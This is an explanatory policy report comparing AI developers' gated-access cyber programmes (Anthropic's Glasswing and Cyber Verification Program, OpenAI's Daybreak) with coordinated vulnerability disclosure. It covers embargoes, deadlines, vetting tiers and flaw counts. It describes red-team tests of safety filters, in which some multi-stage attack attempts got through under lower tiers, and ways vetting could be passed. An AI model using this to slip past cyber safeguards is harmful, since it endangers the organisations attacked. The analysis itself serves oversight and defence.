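# Who governs access to AI models that find software flaws: company programmes compared with government and sector-led vulnerability programmes

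## Two kinds of control: who may use the model, and who learns of the flaw

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a defect in a program that an attacker could use to break its security. For decades people have searched for flaws by reading code and feeding programs malformed input, and they have developed customs about whom to tell when they find one and when to publish it. AI models now do a good part of the searching. In April 2026 the US developer Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws, and offered it to selected organisations through a scheme called Project Glasswing.

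Maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change, had already noticed a change in the AI-written reports of flaws they received. Willison (2026) collected some of their accounts in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux operating system, said that these reports had been obviously wrong for months and then suddenly began to describe real flaws. Daniel Stenberg of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was spending hours a day on them.

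Someone has to decide who may use such a model and who learns of each flaw it finds. Different people usually make these two decisions.

An invented example shows why it is hard to decide who may use the model. A hospital's booking system relies on a small free library that unpacks compressed files. Each file begins with a number that gives its length. The library doesn't check this number, so a false one can make it write past the end of its memory. A security engineer at the hospital asks a model to look for flaws in the code. The model points to the missing check, builds a file that crashes the booking system, and drafts a one-line repair. A criminal who gives the model the same code gets the same file, and can then ask for one that takes over the system. The two requests look alike until the engineer reports the flaw to the library's maintainer or the criminal uses it against the hospital.

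The criminal's file is an exploit, a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. A ban on writing exploits would not cleanly separate the two users, because defenders need exploits too. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, point out that defenders use an exploit mostly as evidence, to prove that a defect matters and help a maintainer decide what to repair first.

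### The life of a flaw

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has long passed flaw reports between finders and software makers. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. The phases can occur out of order, and some repeat.

When the hospital's engineer first sees the missing check, the flaw is a zero-day, meaning that the software's maker does not yet know of it or has not yet patched it. At that point the engineer has only a suspicion, which Pesoli and colleagues call a candidate report. It becomes an accepted vulnerability once the maintainer confirms it. The step between the two is triage, which means checking whether a reported flaw is real, how serious it is and whether it is a duplicate. Models speed up the production of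 candidates far more than they speed up triage. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) notes that maintainers must still reconstruct the conditions in which the code runs, distinguish exploitable flaws from ordinary defects, and decide who may receive the sensitive details.

Pesoli and colleagues calculate the cost of one validated finding as (G + V) / (N × s), where G is the cost of generating candidates, V the cost of checking them, N the number of candidates and s the share that are genuine security flaws. In a made-up example, a model produces 1,000 candidates for $5,000, an expert paid $100 an hour takes two hours to check each one, and one in ten is genuine. Each genuine flaw then costs $2,050, of which $50 is for the model. Doubling the share of genuine candidates would halve that cost to $1,025, while making the model ten times cheaper would save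 $45 per flaw.

Once satisfied that the flaw is real, the engineer reports it privately to the library's maintainer, who repeats the triage. This is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which the finder tells the maker first, and the public after a patch is released or a deadline passes. Some practitioners use the term only for policies under which the maker alone sets the disclosure date. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* reduces the process to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what should I do with this knowledge, and who else needs to know what, and when? The process ends when no one involved needs to take further action or inform anyone else.

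Until then, those who know of the flaw keep it secret under an embargo so that the maker can prepare a patch, the corrected code. The booking system's supplier and every other company that builds on the library would like early notice, but CERT/CC warns that each added party and each added week makes a leak more likely. Someone else who finds the flaw can also end an embargo without any leak. In spring 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors over a flaw named Dirty Frag. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, third parties who had independently found the flaw broke the embargo within hours.

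Software makers customarily get 90 days to fix a flaw before its details are published. The best-known team to use this deadline is Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's own software and other companies'. Under its *90+30 policy*, if a maker releases a patch within 90 days, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so a patch on day 47 means publication on day 77. If the maker misses the deadline, the team publishes them on day 90, unless the maker can promise a patch within 14 more days. For an actively exploited vulnerability, one that attackers are known to be using, the deadline is seven days.

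Google Project Zero (2019) recounts that the team adopted deadlines out of frustration. Its researchers had let makers choose the date for over a decade, during which many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Keeping a flaw secret can leave users exposed because attackers regularly find the same flaws. By July 2025 the team had counted 2,131 flaws under the 90-day deadline and had published 95 of them without a patch, so makers had met the deadline, grace periods included, in 95.5% of cases. This is Google's own tally, and it partly reflects Google's influence. The team acknowledges that some makers put its reports ahead of those without a deadline.

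One objection to publishing an unpatched flaw is that it helps attackers. Project Zero replies that turning one of its reports into a working attack takes so much effort that anyone able to do it could have managed without the report. This was reasonable in 2019, but it assumes that exploits are hard to develop. The Decoder describes an AI system that turned a published patch into a working exploit in 30 minutes, which used to take experienced engineers days. This result also undermines the 30-day grace period after a patch, because the patch itself reveals the flaw.

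No law sets the 90-day period. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* lists reasons to publish sooner than agreed, including active exploitation and a maker who denies the flaw exists.

Public notice of a flaw usually includes a CVE identifier, its number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, so that everyone can refer to the same defect. When disclosure follows the intended order, the patch comes out before the flaw is publicised. On 7 April 2026 an Anthropic researcher described a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a server running the OpenBSD operating system, and Willison traced it to a patch OpenBSD had released on 25 March.

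Neither the finder nor the maintainer controls the last step, installation. The hospital's supplier must build the repaired library into its product, and the hospital must then install the new version. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, stressed that a flaw is fixed for the end user only after that installation. To shorten the wait, Project Zero began a trial in which, about a week after reporting a flaw, it announces that the report exists but withholds the technical details.

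### Control over a tool and control over information

An access programme controls a tool by giving only vetted users access to an AI model, or to a less restricted version of one. A vulnerability programme receives reports of flaws and controls that information by deciding whom to tell and when. It also decides who must act.

Comparing access programmes with vulnerability programmes is useful but imperfect, mainly because their decisions come at different times. The managers of an access programme decide who may use the model before anyone has found a flaw, so they would have to tell a hospital's engineer from a criminal by identity, employer and stated purpose. The people running a vulnerability programme decide who learns of a flaw after it has been found in a particular library, when they can ask how many systems contain it and how long a repair will take.

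Giving the wrong user access to a model is also easier to correct than telling the wrong person about a flaw, because a developer can withdraw access but nobody can withdraw knowledge. The developer can also withdraw access from users who have not abused it, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats the risk of revocation as a problem for any country whose cyber defence comes to depend on a foreign model. An embargo on information about a flaw normally has a set end, while a restriction on a model has one only if the developer or a government sets it.

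In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages and described this as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term borrowed from software security. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) cautioned against applying the idea to AI. They argued that disclosing a software flaw often favours defenders because the maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw entirely, updates reach users automatically, and attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. None of this is guaranteed in AI research. They were writing about the publication of research, not vetted access to a finished model, but their warning also applies to such access, because patching one flaw in a library does not remove other people's ability to find the next.

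Access programmes also affect who learns of a flaw. A user who finds one knows of it before any vulnerability programme does, and whether the software's maker ever learns of it depends on the terms of access and the user's good faith. When a developer scans other people's code with its own model, it controls access to the model and also finds and reports the flaws.

### The case for giving defenders better access

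*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), by Ee, Covino, Labrador and colleagues, set out the argument for unequal access a year before Glasswing. The study calls this "differential access", which means shaping who can use advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published it with support from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites it.

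On this argument, developers usually ask only how a capability could do harm, and restrict it accordingly, without asking which defenders could safely use it. Restriction alone does not keep capabilities from determined attackers, who can use freely downloadable models a little behind the best ones, steal a model, or build their own. If defenders go without in the meantime, the result is an "offensive overhang", in which attackers have tools that their targets lack. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the British government's cyber agency takes a compatible view, that defenders must adopt AI at least as quickly as their adversaries do.

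In the study's framework, access narrows as the model's capabilities become more dangerous. Under "Promote Access", for lower-risk capabilities, the developer opens the model widely and helps defenders adopt it. Under "Manage Access", the developer sorts users into tiers. In the study's example, makers of operating systems and security products get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and researchers can use it to produce an exploit as proof of a flaw, but not to plan a campaign against a named target. Everyone else gets a version with safeguards against both uses. Under "Deny by Default", for the highest-risk capabilities, only a few defenders get access. Others can still benefit indirectly, for example if the developer runs the model and tells software makers what it found.

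The study acknowledges some serious limits. It uses a model's measured skill as a proxy for real-world risk because the detailed analysis of likely attacks needed to justify a given restriction mostly does not exist yet. Defenders given access become targets for anyone who wants the model. Water utilities, schools and clinics already face attacks but are poorly placed to qualify for access, and favouring particular firms may raise competition problems. The study also expects resistance from security researchers, who value openness, and advises developers to be transparent about how they choose who gets access.

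*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) examines whether unequal access works by comparing the large US firms that received Anthropic's Mythos model early with technology firms, mainly Chinese, that Anthropic's terms exclude. Firms with access more than doubled their public disclosures of flaws relative to the excluded firms, and took no longer to fix flaws that others reported. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, because the firms disclosed more flaws while the number exploited did not change. This is decent evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that access prevented attacks. The study is also limited because Anthropic chose which firms got early access and Mosk cannot observe whether users installed the patches.

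Restricted access also gives defenders only a temporary head start. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the builders of models that find software flaws expect equivalents to spread within six to twelve months. Defenders who had no access to the restricted models will then face attackers who can use equivalents without approval.

### Three types of scheme, three tests

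Both kinds of programme can be company-run, government-run or sector-led, depending on whether the AI developer, a state body, or an industry or open-source community makes the decisions. A programme's type does not depend on who funds or advises it. For example, a government that tests a company's model by agreement is not running the company's access programme. Government-run programmes include the clearinghouse, a central body that collects flaw reports, removes duplicates, ranks them and coordinates repair. Another is the equities review, in which a government decides whether to disclose a flaw it knows of or keep it secret for use in its own operations.

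A programme's accountability depends on who decides, by what published criteria, who can overrule or sanction the decider, and whether a refused applicant or an aggrieved software maker can appeal. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* describes the exclusion of African institutions from company-run access as the choice of a private US company, which no policy adopted in Addis Ababa, Nairobi or Pretoria can alter. The same test applies to states, and a ministry can fail it as easily as a company. Published criteria help even where no appeal exists. Project Zero, for example, lists the ten cases in which Google extended a deadline, so outsiders can at least check how often it makes exceptions.

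Transparency to governments varies by which government learns what, how soon, and whether the developer is required to tell it or chooses to. A developer might tell officials how capable a model is, who has access to it, or which unpatched flaws it has found. Only the last of these would help an official break into somebody's computer, so more disclosure is not always better. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces an abstract in which the former US cyber official Melissa Hathaway says she wants disclosure to become a coordinated national and international effort that includes governments. She also notes the tension between a state's interest in repairing flaws and its interest in using them.

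The test of precedent covers both what other developers copy from a scheme and what a law or contract requires them to do. These are separate questions because a developer can drop a copied practice when it becomes inconvenient. Similarity is weak evidence of copying, since two developers with the same problem may find the same solution. Dates, shared wording or a developer's own account of its reasons are better evidence.

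## Anthropic's Project Glasswing and Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 it named eleven partners in Project Glasswing: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these organisations' systems make up a very large part of what attackers around the world could target. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate scheme, but Anthropic offered no such route to anyone else.

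Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million in cash to groups that maintain open-source software. Of the donations, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. After the trial period, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they fed into the model and $125 for every million it produced, so Glasswing was also a way to find customers for an expensive product.

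### From invitations to applications

At first partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. A partner bank that found the missing length check in the hospital's library, for example, could not simply have warned the hospital. In May Anthropic allowed partners to share findings with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers and journalists, as long as they followed responsible disclosure practices. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* describes the earlier terms as much tighter.

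An Anthropic spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal*, in remarks reprinted by Tech Brew, that partners had asked for the confidentiality agreements. This is plausible, since few companies want rivals to hear about security flaws in their products, but it would not have reassured outsiders who ran the same software.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Its yardstick for choosing them was how many people a major attack could affect, which it estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) at more than 100 million for most of the new partners. Each organisation also had to meet security requirements before it got the model. Choosing partners by the number of people affected makes sense if the aim is to protect the most people with the fewest users, but it favours suppliers with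 enormous reach over, for example, a regional water company that is nearly defenceless but serves far fewer people.

Outsiders could not check how Anthropic applied the standard because the company refused to name the organisations or the countries. IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ* repeats a *Financial Times* list of 14 countries that includes Australia, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea and several western European states. The newspaper also reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

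In August Anthropic took a different approach by giving people the model's results without direct access to the model. It argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the risk is greatest when a user can prompt the model directly and steer it towards an attack. A suggested patch alone gives a user much less help with an attack. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans could therefore run Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, inside a scanning product called Claude Security. It searches code they own and returns findings with suggested fixes, which a human must approve. Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund, again in credits, for organisations that help to secure open-source projects.

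Since the spring, Anthropic had also been running the Cyber Verification Program (CVP), which let vetted professionals use its Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks on security work. On 6 October it merged the CVP with Project Glasswing. By then it had also released Claude Fable 5, which made the underlying Mythos model available to the public with hacking work blocked. Anthropic then used vetting mainly to decide who could have the blocks lifted.

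### What the three tiers allow and check

Anyone can still use Anthropic's public models to review code, patch known flaws and search their own code for new ones. Automated filters may interrupt requests that look like hacking, but they interrupt members of the Cyber Verification Program (CVP) less often, depending on their tier. The table follows the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of early December 2026.

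| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised attacks to test defences, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
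| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The checks for Defense Access mostly establish identity. An individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work. Organisations also attest that they require a second proof of identity at login and replace the digital keys to the model at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, organisations must use phishing-resistant login and can no longer use long-lived keys.

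Anthropic asks applicants for Red Team Access to show that they attack systems professionally and with permission. A red team plays the attacker to test an organisation's defences. An in-house team documents its employer's security programme, confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and shows certificates, published work or a redacted test report. A testing firm can qualify with a single item, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE catalogue for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and some proof of recent work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval.

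The hospital's engineer would probably get Defense Access and could ask Claude to confirm that the missing check is a real flaw. A criminal with a genuine passport and a history of reporting flaws might pass the checks too. They would still help, because Anthropic would know the criminal's name and would continue to block exploit writing.

In every tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that knock services offline, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the filters also stop Red Team users in real time if they try to deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems. Lifting those blocks requires Specialized Access, even if the system's owner has given permission.

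Anthropic monitors members by keeping their data and having people review what its automated filters flag. A sizeable exception covers organisations that already had permission to use the Fable or Mythos models with zero data retention. They may use the CVP for internal work on the same terms, which leaves Anthropic much less data to review afterwards. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not yet support human review of flagged use, so at launch Anthropic admitted only those Bedrock customers who were exempt from data retention. Anthropic plans a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which eligible companies would store the data in cloud infrastructure they control while Anthropic keeps some protection against misuse.

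For Specialized Access, Anthropic examines each organisation "in depth in collaboration with the US government". An applicant must show that it has authority to test critical systems and list the tasks that Red Team Access does not cover. Running a power station is not enough by itself. The rules do not specify what the government contributes to a review or who decides if it and Anthropic disagree. The government also has other ways to control access, and in 2026 it used an export-control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

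Existing Glasswing partners moved into the Specialized tier without new approval for the models they already used, which avoided interrupting their work. As a result, many members of the most powerful tier are there because Anthropic invited them in the spring, while newcomers who do the same work must prove a need, which most of those members never had to do.

### What a test of the blocks can show

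Anthropic tested the tiers' settings on Claude Opus 5.5 with CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model must plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. The model attempted each challenge five times under each setting, for 50 attempts per setting. Help Net Security reports that, without CVP access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the model completed the other four. Under Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34.

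The test shows that the settings make a large difference and that Anthropic relies heavily on its vetting. The filters don't block a Red Team user who wants to run this kind of operation, so the remaining protection depends on Anthropic having admitted the right people and noticing if one of them attacks a system without permission. No benchmark of a model can measure either of those things. Somebody would have to submit false applications and see how many succeed to test the vetting, or stage misuse from approved accounts and time the response to test the detection.

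The four successes under Defense Access are a concern because that tier is not meant for simulated attacks and individuals can join it. An attacker needs only one success, although four in 50 is a small share and repeated attempts might attract attention. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the 50 attempts covered only ten challenges and so were not fully independent. The test also did not measure how often the same filters hinder legitimate defensive work, though Anthropic acknowledges that they will still block some approved users by mistake.

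### How many flaws, and who counted them

Anthropic had promised a public report within 90 days of the launch and published its first after 45, on 22 May. In this second post titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which handles much of the web's traffic, counted 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

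The figure of 10,000 is the total number of flaws that partners found in their own software. Outsiders cannot yet examine many of them, because publishing the details before users have installed patches would help attackers. That is a good reason for secrecy, but readers have to rely on the partners, which were pleased with the tool, and on Anthropic, which was selling it.

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those serious candidates. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as serious. If that second rate held for the rest, the 6,202 candidates would contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This projection is reasonable if the checked candidates were representative, which they may not have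 been if reviewers started with the most convincing ones.

By then Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws and knew of patches for 75. It explained the gap by saying that its 90-day deadline had not yet passed for most reports, that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and that the people who write patches were already overloaded. Several of them had asked Anthropic to slow down its reporting.

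Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, wrote that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data looked "fishy", and that Anthropic's refusal to release details amounted to asking for trust. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic could cite some outside evidence on that point, including a report from Britain's AI Security Institute that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks. This only partly answers Schneier, because completing attacks is a different skill from finding flaws.

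According to figures released with the October merger, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's open-source scans found about 5,500 more between April and October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical. These figures are not comparable with the 10,000 from May because the earlier count left out the less serious flaws.

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the data came from only 33 organisations, and that more than 9,300 patches had been released. That is roughly seven patches for every hundred of the approximately 135,000 flaws. The share of flaws repaired could be higher, since one patch can fix several flaws. Even so, Anthropic's partners were finding flaws in their own code much faster than anyone was releasing patches, and this backlog is harder to blame on volunteers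 than the one in open-source software.

Anthropic expects the true total to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The estimate may be based on the response rate, since the 33 partners that answered the survey were about a sixth of the roughly 200 in Glasswing after June. A fivefold increase is reasonable if the others found nearly as many flaws each. They may well have found fewer, because the June group started two months later and organisations with impressive results have more reason to answer a survey.

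The best-documented figures are for open-source software, on a dashboard that Anthropic updates. On 2 November it listed 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%, as real. That rate slightly overstates the model's performance because it includes duplicates of known flaws and flaws the maintainer will not fix. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports and patched 629 of the reported flaws, about 12%.

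The share patched had hardly changed since May, when it was 14% and covered only serious flaws. The comparison is rough because many of the reports behind the November figure are recent, but it makes it more likely that maintainers cannot keep up and less likely that it is simply too early to expect more patches. Most of the 37,966 candidates have not reached a maintainer. For these, Anthropic says the bottleneck is human triage and review, which it relies on outside firms to do.

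To its credit, Anthropic publishes corrections that make it look worse. *About this dashboard* records that three totals fell between October and November after staff found that many reported flaws were duplicates of other findings.

Anthropic also partly answers the complaint about trust by publishing a hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a string of characters computed from the written details, and any change to the text produces a different string. When the flaw becomes public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic has not rewritten the finding since. The hash doesn't show whether a secret finding is real or serious, so outsiders can't judge that until Anthropic discloses the details. The ledger of hashes also covers only Anthropic's own scans, not the partners' 129,000 findings.

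### When Anthropic publishes a flaw

Glasswing partners handle flaws in their own products under their own rules. A separate policy, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, applies when Anthropic finds a flaw in open-source software, or in closed-source software it has permission to examine.

Until the end of 2026, software makers get the customary 90 days to patch a flaw before Anthropic publishes it. For flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, the deadline falls to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others. Suppose Anthropic reports the missing length check to the library's maintainer on 4 January 2027 and rates it as serious. If the maintainer has not answered by 19 January, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator such as CERT/CC. If there is still no patch on 3 February, Anthropic publishes the flaw. A maintainer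 who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, which moves the deadline to 17 February.

If the maintainer releases a patch on 20 January, Anthropic can announce the flaw at once but will normally withhold the full technical details until 19 February to give hospitals 30 days to install the patch. The policy sets a target of seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, with up to seven more if the maintainer needs them. If Anthropic and the maintainer disagree about a flaw's severity, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's judgement, which matters more now that severity decides the deadline. Anthropic may adjust any deadline in exceptional circumstances.

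Anthropic promises to label flaws found by AI, suggest a patch where possible, and generally report only flaws that a human researcher has confirmed. It also promises to try to agree on a manageable pace with the maintainer before sending a large batch to one project. These promises address complaints that curl's maintainer and others had been making about AI-written reports. In practice, 3,225 of the 5,087 flaws on the November dashboard went directly to maintainers without the outside firms' check, and may include false alarms. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* notes that the new deadlines will not apply to findings that no human has reviewed.

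Anthropic announced the shorter deadlines on 16 November, and ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes its two reasons. The old deadline was based on the assumptions that people write patches at human speed and that nobody else would find the same flaw in the meantime. Anthropic believes neither is still true, because models help with repairs and a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Google's Project Zero has reached a similar view. It now publishes flaws after 90 days whether or not a patch exists, and it will cut that to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

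The argument about rediscovery is strong. If an attacker with a comparable model will find the flaw next month anyway, two more months of secrecy mostly protect the attacker. The argument about speed is weaker, at least for volunteers. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average covers only patched flaws, and Anthropic's own dashboard lists many unpatched ones. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned, in a criticism of Project Zero, that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". His warning applies at least as well to Anthropic, which sends maintainers thousands of reports.

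Anthropic has not always kept to its longer, 90-day deadline either. About three weeks after the dashboard appeared, the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that were past 90 days and still secret, with 168 more due within the following month. In November, when it announced the 30-day rule, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that had already passed the 90-day deadline. Each extension probably protected users, but Project Zero got makers to fix flaws on time by publishing the ones they had not fixed. Maintainers who have seen Anthropic grant extensions have some reason to doubt that it will enforce the new deadline.

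### Who can question Anthropic's choices

IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings* quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She thought the June expansion was a good move, but asked whether AI companies should set the terms of such partnerships and decide whom to invite, decisions governments had usually been involved in. She also questioned how much organisations with few resources would gain, since infrastructure operators find it very hard to patch their systems even when they know about a flaw.

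The Next Web described a related complaint, that a few dozen organisations saw Mythos's findings before everyone else. The May change let partners tell more people about flaws, but partners chose whether to do so. Anthropic has consistently replied that some organisations must get access first, because rival models will soon give attackers the same abilities, and that it would widen access as its safeguards improved. By October it had widened access considerably. This addresses the complaint that the group was too small better than it addresses Ji's criticism, since Anthropic still sets the terms.

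Anthropic's published criteria have improved since the spring, when outsiders knew only that partners were important. The October edition of its *Cyber Verification Program* gave several reasons why an organisation might not qualify. Anthropic may be unable to confirm the organisation's identity, its main business may not be defensive, or it may work in a country where someone could divert the technology or a government could compel access to it. Anthropic is also more cautious about suppliers that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are sensible but broad enough to justify almost any refusal, and two similar applicants could not tell from them why one was accepted and the other was not. By early December Anthropic had removed the list and explained less about why it might refuse an applicant, though it gave more detail about what evidence to send.

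A refused applicant can apply again after seven days, ideally with better evidence. This will help someone who sent the wrong document, but not an applicant refused because of its country or customers, since Anthropic will be reviewing the same facts. The rules mention no appeal to anyone else. They also allow Anthropic to narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, and they describe no hearing for a member who thinks Anthropic has misread legitimate work.

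The rules also do not provide for an outside audit of admissions. The security firms that Anthropic hires check whether flaws are real, but they do not review its admissions decisions. An auditor could at least compare accepted and refused applications and report whether Anthropic applied its criteria evenly, without naming any member.

An audit would be most valuable where Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. Applicants need a paid account, so approving more of them can increase Anthropic's revenue. Microsoft, Google and Amazon, three of the first partners, sell access to the model through their clouds. Mosk found that firms with early access pulled ahead of excluded firms in disclosing flaws, which suggests that partners benefit from membership and so have a reason to prefer a small group.

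The sharpest conflict concerns security companies that want to build on Claude. CVP members may use the programme for their own systems but need further approval to serve customers. In early October, Anthropic was accepting applications only for services in which the applicant's own staff run the model and hand over finished work. Makers of scanners and similar products could only register their interest, although since August Anthropic had been working with selected partners on such products and using Mythos 5 in its own scanner, Claude Security.

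Anthropic can defend the delay on safety grounds, because a badly designed product could let strangers direct the model. By December it was accepting applications for defensive products whose users can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. Claude Security has much the same design. Anthropic decides whether both its own product and its competitors' products are safe enough to sell.

At the launch in April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might be best placed to run this kind of work in the medium term. In October it moved the Glasswing partners into a programme that it runs itself, with the US government helping to review the top tier.

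## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

On 5 February 2026, two months before Anthropic named its first Glasswing partners, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, which took applications from the start. People who proved their identity would have fewer security requests blocked. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI said it would judge the person as well as the request, because a request's purpose is often unclear from its wording.

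GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that ties precautions to a model's measured risks. OpenAI did so as a precaution and had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks, according to a company post quoted by Fortune (2026).

On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing launch, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not think it "practical or appropriate" to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. It wanted to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, and automate them over time. The post doesn't mention Anthropic, but this approach clearly contrasts with Glasswing's list of invited partners.

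But OpenAI chose who got its most permissive models. In February it kept these for organisations it invited. In April it gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, which could look for flaws in compiled programs without their source code, to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. On 7 May it offered a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI had mainly trained this model to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much better at hacking than the ordinary GPT-5.5.

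On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for those who write exploits or attack systems with permission. Defenders had often met refusals from all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Red came with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to be better at finding zero-days and combining them into attacks. On 5 November OpenAI announced a successor, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, at first only for selected Red customers.

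### One application, step by step

If the hospital's engineer applies to Daybreak as an individual, they must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. They must also register at least two ways to sign in, including a physical security key. OpenAI then disables passwords and codes sent by email or text message. These sign-in rules make it much harder for a criminal to take over an approved account, but an engineer who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account for good. Existing members had until 1 October to comply.

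Next the engineer verifies their identity, chooses which physical key to use for Daybreak and waits for a result. Completing every step does not guarantee approval. Individuals can apply only for Blue, although a few have Red as an exception.

The hospital could apply instead. Any employee can start the application, but an administrator must approve and submit it. OpenAI may ask about the organisation, its security skills, the defensive work it plans and the accounts it will use. Governments have a separate form. OpenAI says it considers identity and trust, risk, the intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion goes well beyond checking identity, and a hospital that wants to protect its own booking system has a weaker claim to meet it than a security company with thousands of customers.

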